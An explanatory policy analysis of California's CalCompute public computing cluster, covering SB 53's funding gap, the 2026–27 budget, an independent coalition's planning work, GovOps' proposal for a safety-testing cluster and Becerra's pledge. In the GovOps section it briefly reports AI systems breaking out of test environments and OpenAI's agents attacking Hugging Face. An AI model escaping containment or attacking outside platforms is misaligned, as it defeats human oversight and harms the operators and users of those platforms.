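The official analyses of SB 53 contain only one firm figure for CalCompute, and it covers planning. GovOps expected to spend $2.5 million on expert contractors, infrastructure planning and staff, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 review of the bill's costs. The agency gave no breakdown but expected contract workers to do most of the work because time was short. The committee itself estimated a cost between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars. Members' expenses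 would add between a few thousand dollars and the low tens of thousands.

The committee described the University of California's cost of operating the cluster as "unknown but potentially significant" and noted that donations might cover part of it. It did not estimate the cost of construction. The Assembly's floor analysis repeated the same figures in September, so legislators voted on SB 53 without an official cost estimate for the cluster the bill was meant to lead to.

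New York's Empire AI began with roughly $400 million, 160 times the $2.5 million estimated for planning CalCompute. CalCompute could be smaller or larger than Empire AI, but $2.5 million would not buy a useful amount of computing power.

### The claims made in September 2025

SB 53 creates a body to plan the CalCompute cluster, and even that part of the law had no effect until somebody funded it. The official summary at the top of the bill lists "Appropriation: NO", meaning that the measure itself provides no money. Public statements around the signing that said SB 53 "creates" CalCompute, or that it contained an investment, were therefore wrong if taken literally. The Economic Security Project's claim that CalCompute would dilute a concentrated market also described the effects of a cluster that nobody had yet agreed to build.

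Some of this was shorthand. The Assembly's floor analysis first correctly describes a framework that depends on an appropriation, but a couple of pages later refers to a consortium that will "create a public computing cluster". It also includes Wiener's statement that the cluster "will conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large AI models. That research had been the main purpose in the spring of 2024, but the enacted section does not mention it.

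Olle's group knew about the condition. On 7 August 2025, Olle, the other co-sponsors and more than two dozen supporters signed a letter telling the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the CalCompute provisions were "contingent upon appropriation, so do not cause additional state cost". This was accurate, and a good argument to make to a committee concerned with spending. It also meant that the sponsors were promoting CalCompute partly as free, less than eight weeks before the signing statements presented it as an achievement.

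## What became of CalCompute after SB 53 was signed

By early December 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, CalCompute had not been built, and nobody was legally required to write the plan for it. The Legislature had almost certainly not funded it, so the statutory consortium had no members. An independent coalition had started its own report, GovOps had suggested using CalCompute to test AI models for safety, and the governor-elect had promised to pay for the cluster.

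### The 2026–27 budget

The budget for the year beginning 1 July 2026 was the first regular chance to fund the planning work. California's governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, and the Legislature then negotiates a final version. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises lawmakers on spending, listed the new discretionary proposals in the May revision. There were two for GovOps and seven for the University of California, the preferred host for the cluster, but none of these was for CalCompute. The GovOps proposals were $4 million for an education programme called the Learning Lab and $1.3 million for work on federal job-training grants.

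Ten days later, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) listed five GovOps requests, two of them left over from January, and seven items for the Department of Technology, including one for Poppy, the state's own AI assistant. CalCompute does not appear under either heading.

Newsom and legislative leaders announced a final budget deal on 26 June. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) puts total state spending at $351.7 billion, and its entries for GovOps again leave out CalCompute. GovOps had expected the planning to cost $2.5 million, the same amount the budget gave to a honeybee health programme, so California could very likely have afforded it. More likely, though this is a guess, nobody with enough influence made it a priority while Newsom and the Legislature were arguing over cuts to health care.

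These records partly support what Daniel Romo, the independent coalition's director, has said. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports, apparently on Romo's word, that the state omitted CalCompute from the budget in May. CalCompute was certainly absent, but "omitted" suggests that an earlier draft had included it, and none of the three budget documents shows that one did. Romo may still be right, because the Senate agenda would not show a January request that the governor had withdrawn or that the subcommittee had already settled.

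Lawmakers seem unlikely to have added money later, although the Assembly's report mentions possible budget bills in August. In November GovOps was still recommending a way to pay for CalCompute, and on 1 December StateScoop described Romo's group as filling in for a consortium that the agency had not assembled.

Meanwhile, the state was buying AI from private companies. In June, Newsom announced a contract that offered state agencies Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at half price.

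### The independent coalition

Romo's group is separate from the body that SB 53 describes, but the two are easy to confuse. The group has gone by CalCompute, the UC CalCompute Coalition and the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, and StateScoop called it the state's initiative. On Manifund, a website where people raise donations for small projects, the group described itself as a non-profit that formed after SB 53 passed and said it was not a government agency.

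Romo told StateScoop that his group was already working with GovOps and had enough contacts to form a consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," he said. Romo is the only source for that approval. His account is plausible, because an agency with no planning money has little reason to discourage free research. But GovOps's approval could not have made the coalition the statutory consortium, whose members need formal appointments that have to wait for an appropriation. The UC CalCompute Coalition acknowledges on its website that the consortium "has not yet been appointed" and invites candidates to apply for nomination.

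According to StateScoop, the coalition includes researchers from seven Californian universities, among them the University of Southern California and Stanford, and organisations such as New York's Empire AI. The coalition's website has a profile page, UC CalCompute Coalition's *Gov. Gavin Newsom*, for the governor who vetoed SB 1047, so a profile there does not prove membership.

The Manifund appeal set out a research plan in three phases:

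1. By September 2026, the coalition would survey existing computing facilities, identify gaps and estimate what a public cluster would cost. This included finding the point at which owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them.
2. By October, it would propose rules on who could use the cluster, how to prevent misuse and how CalCompute should relate to the University of California.
3. By December, it would cover training, staff and outside partners, including how to avoid depending on one supplier.

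This covers much the same ground as the report that SB 53 requires. The comparison between renting and owning could be especially useful because there is no official cost estimate. In December, though, Romo put more emphasis on a map of which institutions have computing capacity, which need it and how they could share it. He hoped to keep the map up to date after January. A good map would help, but it would not show how much the state should spend.

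The coalition asked Manifund's donors for $3,700 to pay for language models for research and drafting, and $10,000 to rent compute. The total is about 0.5 per cent of what GovOps expected to spend on planning. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $10,000 would pay for 5,000 GPU-hours, about a ninth of what the hypothetical wildfire-smoke laboratory needed for a single model. The coalition can review documents and interview people on that budget, but a reliable construction estimate for a data centre probably needs paid engineers.

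The coalition's January report will have the same legal status as one from any other advocacy group. Section 11546.8, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires GovOps to submit "a report from the consortium". California's register of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, gives a due date of 1 January 2027 and no filing date. The coalition told donors that its own report was "due to the California legislature" and that it had a "mandate", but neither is true in law. GovOps could still endorse the report, a legislator could turn its recommendations into a bill, and a future statutory consortium could reuse the research.

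The role of Olle's organisation is unclear. The UC CalCompute Coalition names the Economic Security Project and Encode as partners but does not explain what partners do. The link rests on the coalition's own claim, which is about the national non-profit rather than Economic Security California Action and does not show that Olle or her staff helped with the research. The budget documents do not record who lobbied for what, so they do not show whether her group pressed for the missing $2.5 million.

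### GovOps's proposal for a testing cluster

CalCompute returned to official policy in the autumn because of a series of safety incidents. In September, after AI systems broke out of test environments and attacked outside platforms, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. GovOps wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

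The report's main proposals are much stricter than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The announcement's headline recommendations did not include CalCompute.

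StateScoop reported on the GovOps proposal, which would make CalCompute a publicly owned and operated resource where independent researchers could test advanced models, check whether safety measures work and look for security risks. The state would fund it through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety.

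A compulsory surcharge is better than the donations SB 53 allows because it gives the companies that pay it much less influence. But it may not raise much. At an illustrative rate of 10%, developers would have to spend $25 million on verification for the surcharge to cover GovOps's planning estimate, and $4 billion for it to match the $400 million that launched Empire AI.

The money could also be slow to arrive. According to The Next Web (2026), SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, gives GovOps until 1 January 2028 to certify verification organisations, although Newsom has told agencies to move faster. In praise collected by Newsom's office, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted that the GovOps report leaves the Legislature to decide who pays the verification organisations and who selects them. Lawmakers would need to settle that before designing a surcharge on the fees.

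Independent testing needs computing power. The evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had an AI model read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. OpenAI supplied the credits free, according to The Next Web, so the investigators depended on the company they were investigating. A public cluster could partly reduce that dependence. It could run models whose files are publicly available, but it could run a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company handed over the files, voluntarily or because a law required it. Holding those files would make the cluster a target for thieves.

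This purpose is narrower than the one Olle and her colleagues campaigned for. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Economic Security Project described CalCompute as a way "to broaden access to artificial intelligence development resources", which would obviously include a start-up building a medical model. The GovOps proposal, as StateScoop summarised it, more obviously suits a researcher testing whether someone else's model can help a hacker. The start-up might get no access to CalCompute, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would keep nearly all their cloud customers.

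One cluster could do both jobs, but its managers would have to choose between them whenever chips ran short. Testing would probably take priority if verification fees paid for the machines, since developers could reasonably object to subsidising their future competitors. Giving testing priority would also bring CalCompute closer to its original purpose in SB 1047. Romo supports the GovOps recommendations but told StateScoop that safety testing was "such a small aspect" of what communities need.

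### Xavier Becerra's position

Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who won the November 2026 election for governor, has promised to build the broader version. His campaign's undated policy agenda, *Artificial Intelligence*, pledges in a separate item headed "Fund CalCompute" to "fund CalCompute fully and make it operational" so that start-ups, researchers and public institutions can use advanced AI infrastructure. That is very close to Olle's argument and much more than SB 53 requires. The agenda gives no budget, size or date, so it is unclear what "fully" means.

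CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September, during the campaign, that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies. But by 19 November, in a statement that Newsom's office republished, Becerra had promised to work quickly with the Legislature, starting in January, on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He did not mention CalCompute.

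The omission suggests that CalCompute is not Becerra's top priority, but he was responding to a report about safety, so it doesn't mean he has dropped his campaign promise. A cluster needs money every year, whereas a governor can put safety rules into a bill at little cost to the state.

CalCompute also needs a site, and Californians have become wary of data centres. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, interviewed for StateScoop's *How do California’s gubernatorial candidates stack up on AI & tech policy?*, pointed to a referendum in Monterey Park in which 87% of voters supported a moratorium. Becerra's agenda would require data centres to use clean energy and pay their own energy costs. A public cluster would presumably have to meet the same conditions, which would make his promise more expensive to keep.

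### Public computing elsewhere

Other governments have already paid for public clusters, so California can see what they bought. The coalition's website has an undated table of these programmes. It covers their funding and hardware but not their results, so it cannot show whether researchers do better work with a public cluster than they would with the same money to spend on commercial cloud services.

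The coalition considers New York's Empire AI, a $400 million university consortium, the closest American equivalent to CalCompute. Empire AI shows that a state can raise substantial funding for AI research without waiting for the federal government. But it excludes outside companies, so a California version with the same rule would not help the start-ups included in Becerra's promise.

Britain's AI Research Resource serves researchers based in the UK and has cost £300 million, according to the coalition. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about the same as the cost of Empire AI, which serves a group of universities in a single state. California can afford a cluster on this scale, since its budget is nearly a thousand times that amount. The European Union has budgeted far more, €7 billion for public supercomputing between 2021 and 2027, and gives researchers free access.

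The best guide to CalCompute's possible size is the federal National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that offers researchers computing time. The coalition puts its capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is more than 70 times what Stanford's language researchers had in 2024, but about one seventieth of Meta's target for that year. One user running the whole system at top speed would need about ten months to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. The coalition calls this capacity insufficient for national research needs, though it would be substantial for a single state. The long training time suggests that a cluster of this size would be poorly suited to building one of the most powerful models in secret.

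California's public universities already run some computing facilities, including the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and may soon build more. In November 2026 a CalMatters article republished by inewsource reported that the state's community colleges were asking for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they said would cost a "fraction" of what commercial services charge. The University of California was considering something similar but had no formal proposal, and California State University was in early talks with both.

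The colleges' claim about cost is plausible. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month for ChatGPT. If the new network served all of the community colleges' roughly two million students, $21 million would be about $10 per student, the same as one month of ChatGPT at that price. This comparison leaves out later running costs, and students may prefer ChatGPT. The University of California announced another deal with OpenAI that same month.

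These networks would mostly give students and staff an alternative to commercial chatbots, rather than computing power for training new models or testing other companies' systems. But the community colleges have a specific use in mind, and they have asked for more than eight times the planning money that CalCompute failed to get. If the universities go ahead separately, the state could have several public AI systems before anyone appoints the consortium that SB 53 describes.
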